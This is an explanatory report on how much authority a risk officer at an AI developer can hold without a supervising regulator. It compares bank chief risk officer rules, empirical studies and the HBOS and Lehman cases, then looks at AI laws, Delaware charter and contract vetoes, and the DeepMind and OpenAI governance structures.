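# What authority can an AI lab's risk officer hold without a regulator?

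## What stands behind a bank's risk officer, and what could replace it

A chief risk officer is the senior employee who judges whether a company's risks are acceptable. Since the 2008 financial crisis, authorities in the United States and many other countries have required large banks to have one. Companies that develop advanced AI now have people doing a similar job. Before a company releases a new model, someone must judge whether it could help a user do things like break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Officer for this, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has given a board committee the power to halt a release.

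A risk officer's job is hardest when they have to tell the chief executive that a profitable product should wait. The chief executive may agree, overrule the officer, commission a more convenient assessment or look for a new officer. Which of these happens depends a good deal on who stands behind the officer. In a large bank the board does, and behind the board is a supervisor, a public authority that examines the bank continuously and can order changes or impose penalties. An AI company also has a board, but it has nothing quite like the supervisor.

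### The officer's place in a bank

Banks divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the business units, which take the risks. A team that lends to property developers, for example, has to identify, assess and report the risk of each loan. The second line includes a risk management function, independent of the business units, which measures risk across the whole bank and checks whether the units stay within their limits. The second line also includes a compliance function, which does similar work for laws and internal policies. The third line is internal audit. Its auditors, who had no part in designing or running the first two lines, check whether those lines work and give the board their opinion.

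The chief risk officer heads the risk management function, which puts the officer close enough to the business to see decisions coming and to take part in discussions of strategy, new products and pay. But the officer may not run anything that earns revenue, because someone whose bonus grew with the bank's property lending would be inclined to favor it.

The scheme fits an AI company fairly well. Research and product teams correspond to the business units, and the people who test models for dangerous abilities correspond to the risk function. However, the counterpart to internal audit is much less developed.

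### What the rules after 2008 give the officer

The Basel Committee, the main global standard-setter for bank regulation, set out the international template for a bank's risk officer in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which it has since condensed in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026). Under these principles, large and internationally active banks should have a chief risk officer who holds no other senior post, such as chief financial officer. The officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee, have unrestricted access to both, and be able to meet them without any executive directors present.

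A bank's board or its risk committee should approve the risk officer's appointment and removal. It should also approve the officer's pay and budget, because a chief executive who cannot dismiss the officer might still leave the office short of staff. If the officer leaves, the bank should announce the departure publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

The Basel Committee expects a bank's risk function to influence decisions and challenge them when necessary, but does not give it a general right to stop them. The Committee mentions a veto only in a footnote, about risk officers who sit on the committee that approves loans. Some banks let these officers block loans but not approve them, because an officer who has approved a loan is poorly placed to criticise it later. Apart from that veto, risk officers have authority mostly because they are hard to bypass and awkward to remove.

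The Basel Committee's decisions also have "no legal force", according to its *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), and each country writes the committee's principles into its own rules as it sees fit. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2018) made the whole dismissal safeguard binding by writing "must" where the committee wrote "should". India chose a different protection. From January 2027, its banks will ordinarily appoint risk officers for fixed terms, according to caalley's *RBI consolidates governance norms for risk, compliance and audit functions* (2026), a report for Indian accountants.

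A Federal Reserve rule dating from 2014 requires US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with $100 billion or more in assets to appoint a chief risk officer. The rule is part of the enhanced prudential standards that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), and the eCFR, the government's online edition, shows it still in force in 2026. The officer must have experience of risk at large, complex financial firms, and the officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. The officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which must review the officer's reports at least quarterly. The committee's chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years.

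The American rule has no safeguard against dismissal, so a US bank that fires its risk officer for being too cautious breaks this particular rule only if it then leaves the post empty.

### What the supervisor does

Under these rules, the supervisor has four separate jobs, and a substitute might do one of them well and the others not at all.

The supervisor requires banks above a certain size to have a risk officer, so a chief executive cannot abolish the post in a bad year, and competing banks above that size have to pay for one too.

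In countries that have adopted the Basel safeguard, the supervisor helps protect a bank's risk officer from dismissal. It does this mainly by asking the bank why the officer left, rather than by forbidding the dismissal. The question is uncomfortable for the bank because the supervisor has power over it and the officer is free to give a different account.

Supervisors also check information for themselves. The Basel Committee expects them to read internal documents, interview staff, and talk regularly with the board and the heads of risk and audit. This can reveal facts that are almost impossible to see from outside. In May 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's federal and state supervisors wrote to its board in a letter made public the following year (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California DFPI, 2023). Their examiners had found that the board's risk committee held no private sessions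 with the chief risk officer and relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the officer's performance. The bank's internal risk committees gave advice but made no decisions. These limits on the officer's independence might not have appeared on an organisation chart.

Finally, the supervisor penalises failures. That letter gave the board three months to produce a plan, which had to include private sessions with the heads of risk and audit. If a bank does not comply, supervisors can escalate. In the committee's scheme, their tools may extend to imposing sanctions and forcing changes in senior management or the board.

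This backing is imperfect. Silicon Valley Bank's risk officer left in April 2022, after the bank and its supervisors had concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a bank that large. The post stayed vacant until December, but supervisors decided not to cite a violation because the bank was looking for a successor. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its review of the bank's March 2023 collapse, also found that supervisors had let strong financial performance offset their worries about governance.

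### Five substitutes and four tests

A "lever" here means any source of authority that lets a risk officer delay or stop a decision the chief executive wants. AI companies, and people trying to influence them, have tried five kinds.

- A company can write a release veto, meaning a power to stop a model from being released even though management wants to release it, into its charter (the certificate of incorporation, its highest internal legal document) or another founding document.
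- It can make a threshold commitment, a public promise to take stated precautions, or to pause, once a model reaches a stated capability, usually as part of a published policy on severe risks known as a safety framework.
- It can have the risk officer report to an independent board committee, or to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.
- Investors and insurers can attach safety conditions to their money or their cover.
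- An external auditor, an outside body that gives its own opinion, can check the company's models, its risk reports or its compliance with its own policies.

All of these look fine when waiting costs the company little, so they should be judged by how well they hold under commercial pressure. Under that pressure, waiting can mean lost revenue, customers leaving for a rival with an earlier release, investors disappointed by slower growth, and a fall in the value of executives' own shares. Four tests help predict how well each will hold, and the example of the bank's risk officer shows how the tests work.

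1. Who can remove the lever? A bank cannot repeal the rule that requires a risk officer; only public authorities can. If the chief executive or a friendly board can delete the lever in an afternoon, it will probably last until the first expensive disagreement.
2. Who can enforce it? The supervisor can, without waiting for anyone inside the bank to complain. Some levers have no enforcer outside the company, and others have one in theory who would never learn of the breach.
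3. Who appoints and pays those who use it? Here the bank's arrangement is weaker than it looks, since the bank still pays the officer. Board approval and the rule on pay soften the conflict without removing it.
4. Does it act before the risk is taken? The officer can object to a new product before launch. The supervisor mostly arrives later, examines how the bank makes decisions and leaves individual loans to the bank.

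The fourth test probably matters more for AI than for banking. A bad loan takes months or years to go wrong, so a supervisor may have time to notice, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot get them back.

### How far "no regulator" is true in December 2026

Several governments now regulate advanced AI, so AI companies lack a regulator only in the narrower sense that none of the main laws creates an authority that backs a company's risk officer as a bank supervisor does. An AI company's risk officer is in roughly the position of a bank's before 2008, when the job existed but little outside the bank protected it.

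| Law | Requires a risk officer? | Protects the officer from dismissal? | Requires approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Only for whistleblowing | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No, though a voluntary code suggests one | Only for reporting breaches | No |
| US federal law | No AI statute that does | No AI statute that does | No |

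California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the American laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The largest developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill digest hosted by CalMatters. The framework must cover internal governance controls, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but each company decides what those controls are. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency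 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the regime "foundational but limited".

SB 53 does give a risk officer some legal backing. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, and a large developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as one. So if the framework requires the risk officer to approve every model before release, releasing one without that approval violates state law. But the company can later remove this requirement, provided it publishes the change with a justification.

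The whistleblower provisions protect a risk officer less than they seem to. They bar retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That group clearly includes risk officers. But the law protects reporting, so an officer who repeatedly says no and loses the job for being "difficult to work with" would first have to show that a protected report played a part in the dismissal.

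California may go further. Newsom has signed two more laws, summarised in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 813 sets up state-approved verification organisations whose audits are voluntary, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one. Moses adds that nothing yet sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. Recommendations the state published on 18 November 2026 would change this. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to limit how far AI systems design their own successors. Together these would come close to creating a supervisor. But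 they are proposals, and none of the headline ones concerns who appoints or dismisses a company's risk officer.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, places its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. The department's existing staff know what a chief risk officer does, but the Act gives the new office no authority over whether an AI company has one.

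The European Union goes furthest on internal roles. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not approve models before release. The Act does not mention a risk officer. Companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which suggests that an executive with no responsibility for research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, should monitor these risks. This role is roughly the bank's second line of defence, but the code has no counterpart to the Basel safeguard on dismissal.

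In Washington the argument has mostly been about whether states may regulate AI at all. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, and the White House wanted the state laws stopped. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed to override them for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, which the states had not done. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The dispute continued at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described a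 privacy organisation that had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the state laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

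## Bank risk officers before supervisors protected them, up to 2008

Large American banks began appointing chief risk officers well before any rule required it. Among 72 of the largest, 40% had one in 1994 and all had one by 2008, according to Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012). As losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) mounted, American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) observed that risk officers were gaining importance just when the industry seemed to have failed at managing risk.

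Supervisors still examined these banks' books, set minimum levels of capital and pressed them to manage risk better. But each bank decided how much to pay its risk officer, whom the officer reported to and when to remove the officer. Those officers had about as much authority as their banks chose to give them, and there were enough of them for researchers to compare.

### Powerful officers and smaller losses

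Ellul and Yerramilli asked whether banks with stronger risk functions fared better in the 2008 crisis. They scored the risk functions of 72 listed bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Four of the six items in the score concern the officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent members had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The score is an average of the six items, weighted to capture as much as possible of what they have in common.

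The measure of risk was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the whole sample, this was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis (roughly the gap between an average bank and a fairly strong one) had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same gap in scores went with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would turn an average bad-day fall of 4.7% into about 4.1%, so the effect is useful but modest.

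Banks with high scores had better stock returns than the rest only during the crisis, so a chief executive looking at the share price in 2005 would have seen little reason to give the risk officer more power.

The score's main weakness is that it combines measures of the officer and the board. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated with the officer's relative pay. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, neither measure alone predicted tail risk. Some of the pay figures are also guesses, because companies disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. The researchers assumed that an officer outside that group earned slightly less than the fifth.

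Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared banks by whom their risk officer reported to. Their sample had 372 American banks, but they had details of reporting lines for only 85, mostly larger ones. Shares in those 85 banks lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than banks with no recorded line to either the board or the chief executive. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. Whether the officer sat on the executive board made no clear difference.

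These effects are very large, but the estimates are based on only seven officers who reported to the board and six who reported to the chief executive. A couple of banks that did well or badly for unrelated reasons could change the estimates a great deal. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no valid statistical instrument for ruling out hidden differences between the banks. They measured shareholders' returns and bank profits, which only roughly indicate how much danger a bank creates for everyone else.

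Their findings suggest that how often a risk committee meets matters more than whether a bank has one. Having a dedicated committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting it held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some versions of the analysis they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards may have pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth before the crisis by taking risks that later went wrong. If so, a director who is independent of management but wants the same growth is of limited help to a risk officer.

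Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied subprime mortgages that lenders made and then sold to investors. They measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five highest-paid executives. According to Ellul and Yerramilli's summary, lenders with more powerful risk managers made loans that defaulted less often. But Ellul and Yerramilli elsewhere describe a similar measure in the same work as the power of the chief financial officer, so it is a little unclear whose power was measured. A lender that pays its risk manager well may also just be careful in general.

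Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. Ordinary supervision evidently did not guarantee careful lending, so differences inside each company could still matter a lot.

### Why appointing an officer could go with more risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. This seems to contradict the other three studies. The paper covered 157 of the largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto.

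One of their two explanations is that risk officers arrived with an agenda of their own. In a release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell describes how officers "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits. Banks had kept a margin of safety below their risk limits, and the officers came to see that margin as a waste of shareholders' money. Derivatives let them bring the bank's risk up to the limit. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of bank risk officers, also found officers who saw themselves as partners of the business. Some wanted an expert's voice in key decisions, while others wanted to build risk into the way the bank measured performance.

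The other explanation is that once a bank had a senior person in charge of risk, its trading desk managers could feel that someone was taking care of the problem, and so police their own behavior less. Psychologists call a similar effect in individuals "moral licensing," in which people who have done something virtuous feel freer to misbehave.

The studies seem to contradict each other mostly because they measured different things. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin counted appointments, so a bank that hired a risk officer and then ignored them still counts as having one. The other studies mainly measured how much power the officer had, through pay, rank or reporting line. Appointing a risk officer can therefore increase a bank's risk even if giving the officer real power reduces it.

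The studies also measured different outcomes. A bank that holds more derivatives won't necessarily lose more money, because banks use some derivatives to protect themselves. After allowing for bank size, Ellul and Yerramilli found no clear link between a bank's score before the crisis and the volume of derivatives it held for trading during the crisis. So a strong risk function might reduce a bank's losses without changing how much it trades.

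But part of the clash is probably real. Giving risk officers more power could make things worse if they believe their job is to use up all the permitted risk. Pay and reporting lines measure how much influence an officer has but not how the officer wants to use it.

### Did powerful officers make banks safer, or did safer banks empower their officers?

All four studies have a selection problem, because a chief executive's attitude to risk can affect both the risk officer's power and the bank's losses. A cautious chief executive might pay the risk officer well and would have avoided subprime mortgages anyway, while an aggressive one might keep an equally good officer at a distance. The cautious bank would then lose less in the crisis, and a researcher comparing the two might credit its powerful risk officer, who may have changed nothing.

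The bias can also make risk officers look less effective than they are, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to build a strong risk function. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks with larger derivatives trading operations and thinner capital tended to have higher scores. The same motive could explain part of what Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found, since a bank moving into complex derivatives might hire a risk officer to handle them.

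To see which tendency was stronger, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The worst-hit banks had lower scores for their risk functions than other banks in the following years, and improved them no faster. They should have improved the most if banks strengthen their risk functions in response to danger. The result suggests that some banks have a lastingly cautious culture and others a lastingly aggressive one, which would make risk officers look more useful than they are.

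Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any trait that stays constant, such as a cautious culture. In this comparison, a higher overall score was still linked to lower tail risk. However, the comparison doesn't remove the effect of changes in a board's attitude to risk. After a scare, a board may cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year, which would make the promotion seem to have caused the cut.

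Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for an instrument, a variable that would affect a bank's risk only by changing the strength of its risk function. For each bank, they used the average rise in score between 1998 and 2000 among *other* banks of similar size. This average predicted the strength of the bank's own risk function in later years but could not directly reflect that bank's appetite for risk. They again found that banks with stronger risk functions had lower tail risk.

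The argument holds only if the other banks' changes are not separately connected to the bank's later risk. This is plausible but uncertain, because banks of similar size often enter the same businesses and face the same pressure from supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole link.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided a cleaner test. It originally required listed banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to create these roles because of the law with banks that already had them, and separately with banks just below the size thresholds. The legal requirement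 removes much of the selection problem, because appointing an officer only to comply with the law is not a sign that a bank is unusually cautious.

Neither the officer nor the committee reduced risk. One of the two methods gave weak evidence that having an officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not attribute the fall to the new posts.

This doesn't refute Ellul and Yerramilli, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested a narrower question, the effect of *having* an officer at banks that had not appointed one voluntarily. Such a bank may well choose someone who will cause no trouble. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also counted only executives with the word "risk" in their title, while Ellul and Yerramilli accepted others, for example a chief credit officer with bank-wide responsibility. And other parts of Dodd-Frank, such as its stress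 tests, arrived at about the same time and may have hidden a small effect.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that banks with powerful risk officers had smaller losses, but weaker evidence that the officers were the reason. There is hardly any evidence that having a risk officer helps if the officer lacks power.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Statistics provide little information about what happens when an officer objects. Two well-known cases provide some evidence, but both come from banks that later collapsed, and officers whose warnings proved mistaken rarely become famous.

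Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank formed in 2001. He was not the bank's chief risk officer. He checked whether the bank complied with the rules of its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, and he reported to the group finance director. In evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009, Moore said he had told the board that the bank was going too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He also said the finance director had prevented the board's minutes from properly recording Moore's advice to slow down.

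James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed Moore in late 2004 during a reorganisation of the bank's risk functions. Moore complained that the new group risk director who took over had a background in sales. He claimed unfair dismissal, and the bank settled on terms that restricted what he could say. HBOS nearly failed in 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over with government support.

Crosby and HBOS denied that the warnings had anything to do with the dismissal. The accounting firm KPMG had investigated Moore's allegations at the time and had not upheld them, and the Financial Services Authority had accepted its conclusions. But KPMG was the bank's auditor, and Crosby had joined the Financial Services Authority's board earlier in 2004. These ties make the investigation less reassuring than an independent inquiry, though they don't show that it was wrong. Crosby resigned from the authority the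 day after Moore's evidence became public but continued to reject the allegations.

People also disagree about whether Moore foresaw what went wrong. His work had focused heavily on how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, but the largest losses came from lending to companies, especially in commercial property. His more general warning, that the bank had grown faster than its controls, proved more accurate. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the bank's central risk function was weak by design. The function's later heads had little experience of risk work and could expect their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank.

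### Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers

Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers and an experienced specialist, had a stronger position on paper. But she answered to senior management, and the board's finance and risk committee met only about twice a year in the period before the bank collapsed.

In 2006 Lehman began to put much more of its own money into commercial property and risky corporate loans. Antoncic was among the executives who resisted the increase. Management raised the bank's own limit on total risk three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion, according to Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner who reported on the bankruptcy in 2010. In 2007 Lehman moved Antoncic to a job dealing with government policy and put its chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, in charge of risk. The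 bank filed for bankruptcy in September 2008.

Antoncic later told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that senior managers had been pushing too hard. A memoir by the former Lehman trader Lawrence McDonald says executives shut her out of important discussions. It is harder to establish why Lehman moved her, or whether she could have stopped the investments had she stayed. After a detailed investigation with access to the bank's emails, Valukas concluded that management's decisions about risk were poor business judgments but did not give grounds for a legal claim. He found no one whom a court would be likely to hold liable for disregarding the risk officer's limits.

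Lehman also had a supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which monitored it under a voluntary programme. The Commission knew that Lehman was exceeding its risk limits and let management decide what to do about it.

HBOS eliminated Moore's job in a reorganisation, and Lehman moved Antoncic to another role. Neither chief executive had to win an argument about risk in front of the board and then defend the result in public. Each bank could describe the change as ordinary management, so it is hard to prove that either officer lost the job for being cautious.

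### What carries over to an AI company

An AI company could make the same moves as easily. A risk officer's title is poor evidence of real authority, and so is a safety committee that rarely meets. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether the officer reports to someone other than the chief executive, and whether the company could reassign the officer without explaining why to anyone. The banks' experience also suggests that researchers and product managers at AI companies may take less care with a model because they assume the safety team will catch any problem. That possibility would be worth testing.

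The numbers from banks do not apply to AI companies, because a bank's risk is easier to measure. A bank can set its limits in dollars and see when it has exceeded them. A risk officer at an AI company may have to judge how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that.

The bank studies also relied on dozens or hundreds of companies, years of loan defaults, and a crisis that hit all of them at about the same time. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they have not been through a common disaster from which to judge whose risk officer was right. If an officer delays a model for three months and nothing terrible happens, the delay may have prevented a catastrophe or only cost three months of revenue. Share prices were a partial test of risk officers' judgment at banks, but they would not work as one at AI developers, because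 most victims of a catastrophe would own no shares in the company that caused it.

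## Vetoes in founding documents, 2014 to November 2023

HBOS and Lehman each got rid of the person who objected without having to break a written rule. An AI company could write a rule that nobody may release a model until the risk officer approves it. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI tried related ideas early on, when their companies earned little and had little to lose by promising restraint.

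How long such a rule lasts depends largely on which document contains it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs most of the details.

### Who can overrule a Delaware board

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a company's board of directors to manage its "business and affairs" or direct the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore give part of the board's power to someone else, even an employee who is not a director. A board resolution can't do this, and neither can a bylaw, which is an internal company rule on matters such as meetings and officers' duties.

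A veto over management is much easier to create than a veto over the board. A company can use a resolution or bylaw to forbid its chief executive from releasing a model without the risk officer's signature. But the board can still overrule the officer, and a bylaw preventing this would probably be invalid. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a proposed bylaw that would have required the board to pay certain election expenses even when the directors' duties to the company forbade it.

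The law on contracts was less clear until a dispute over Moelis & Company, an investment bank that went public in 2014. An agreement between the company and its founder, Ken Moelis, required the board to get his consent for a long list of decisions. A pension fund that had owned shares since 2014 sued in March 2023, arguing that the agreement restricted the board's authority under section 141(a), according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*.

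In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, agreed with the fund and struck down the consent requirements. But the court noted that Moelis could have obtained most of the same control by amending the charter or issuing a "golden share", according to Pierson Ferdinand's *Moelis and its aftermath*. A golden share carries special rights over how the company is run but no claim on its profits. Corporate lawyers complained that the court was putting form above substance. The court had already written that "formality matters", as quoted in DarrowEverett's *How New Delaware Amendments Impact Stockholder, Merger Agreements*.

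The legislature sided with the lawyers by adding section 122(18), in force since August 2024. It lets a company give consent rights by contract to current or prospective stockholders, even if its charter doesn't mention those rights, according to Winston & Strawn's *Delaware passes controversial amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*. The amendments also cover older contracts (Fenwick, *Delaware Adopts Important Amendments to Its General Corporation Law*). In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the fund had sued too late, almost ten years after the agreement. The court did not rule on the new section or on whether the consent rights had been valid, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026).

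The statute therefore allows a contractual veto, although the state's highest court has not yet ruled on the question. To hold one, a risk officer must own shares or be about to, so an ordinary employment contract would not be enough, but including a few shares in the officer's pay would probably solve this. The veto might also give the officer new legal duties. Hiatt (2025) examines whether a minority stockholder with such vetoes could count as a controlling shareholder. Controlling shareholders can owe duties to the other investors, so if courts decided the officer was one, investors might sue the officer for blocking a profitable release.

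### The same veto at four levels

Suppose an AI company has seven directors and 100 million shares with one vote each. It adopts this rule: "The company will not release a model without the risk officer's written approval." Assume Delaware's default voting rules apply and, as at most companies, the charter lets the board amend the bylaws.

| Where the rule is | Votes needed to remove it | Who can sue if the company ignores it |
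|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | 3 directors | In practice, nobody |
| Bylaw | 3 directors, or as few as 25,000,001 shares | Any stockholder |
| Contract with the officer as a stockholder | 3 directors and the officer | The officer |
| Charter | 3 directors and 50,000,001 shares | Any stockholder |
| Charter, with a special share | 3 directors, 50,000,001 shares and the special share's holder | Any stockholder, including that holder |

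Three directors are enough because four of the seven can hold a valid meeting, and three are a majority of four. Stockholders can likewise repeal a bylaw with a majority of the shares represented at a meeting, and a meeting needs just over half of all shares. A charter amendment is harder because it needs a majority of all shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

The board resolution is therefore the weakest version, since the board can approve a particular release without openly repealing the general rule. A bylaw is only slightly stronger. Stockholders can enforce it, but the board can change it before the next release.

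If the veto is in a contract, the directors can no longer remove it on their own. But the company can break the contract and offer to pay damages, so the officer would have to take their own employer to court to block the release, possibly within a few days. If the company was publishing the model's weights, a court order that came a day late would be of little use.

The strength of a veto in the charter depends on who owns the shares. If the founders hold 51% of the votes and control the board, they can amend the charter on their own. A special share prevents this by giving its holder a separate vote on any change to the veto, so a majority of ordinary shares can't remove the veto on its own. Anthropic has a special class of shares, but it is used to elect directors rather than to block releases.

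Even then, the drafter would have to close some gaps. Delaware lets a company replace its charter through a merger, so the special share needs a vote on mergers too. The rule should cover subsidiaries, because a charter binds only the company it belongs to. It should also define "release". Otherwise, the company could give a model to thousands of its employees, or use it to build the next model, without asking the risk officer.

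The same three directors can get around all five versions more easily by dismissing the risk officer and appointing someone more agreeable, whose signature satisfies the rule. If the contract names a particular person, that person might keep the veto after being fired, but would no longer see the test results needed to use it sensibly. The veto therefore needs a companion rule, which could require the special share's holder to consent before the company appoints or removes the risk officer, much as the Basel principles require of a bank's board.

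### What public benefit status adds

An AI company can also become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on its structure, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this lets the board pursue all three goals at once.

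This status gives legal protection to directors who support a cautious risk officer, but does much less to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and at a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is worth $100 billion, that is a stake of $2 billion. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so going public lets many more stockholders sue. People harmed by a model cannot sue under this duty unless they own enough shares.

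Even a stockholder with standing would probably struggle to win. The statute protects directors who make an informed decision, have no conflict of interest and reach a result that a person of sound judgment could have approved. A board that read the risk officer's objections carefully and released the model anyway might well meet that standard. Since 2020, an ordinary majority of the shares has also been enough to give up the status.

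### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, DeepMind negotiated an agreement to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the board, and the public never learned of any project that the board stopped. The board may have influenced decisions privately, but outsiders could not check.

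The arrangement was closest to the contract version of the veto and had the same enforcement problem. The founders had the best reason to insist on the ethics board, but they had most of their bargaining power before they signed. After the sale, they worked for Google and depended on its money.

DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence. Their options included a partial spin-out and a structure like a non-profit's, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The founders thought a single company should not control technology as powerful as the one they were researching, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Verge summarised in May 2021. Google refused, and DeepMind told staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review its work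 instead.

Google owned DeepMind and covered its large losses. DeepMind's leaders could have resigned, but they could not have taken the company with them and would have needed someone else to pay for computers. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

DeepMind's remaining independence seems to have relied heavily on Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive. In August 2026 several engineers told Fortune they worried that losing Hassabis in a reshuffle meant the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputed this and said DeepMind kept its research autonomy. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary from the same year, contrasts the conditions on which Hassabis had sold the company with Google's deal to let the US Department of War use its models for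 almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Nobody outside Google could enforce whatever it promised in 2014.

### OpenAI's non-profit board

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who had sold control of their lab, OpenAI's founders kept control of theirs. They set up OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, fully controlled by the non-profit's board, to raise money from investors. A non-profit has no stockholders, so the directors chose their own successors and no investor could vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a seat on the board.

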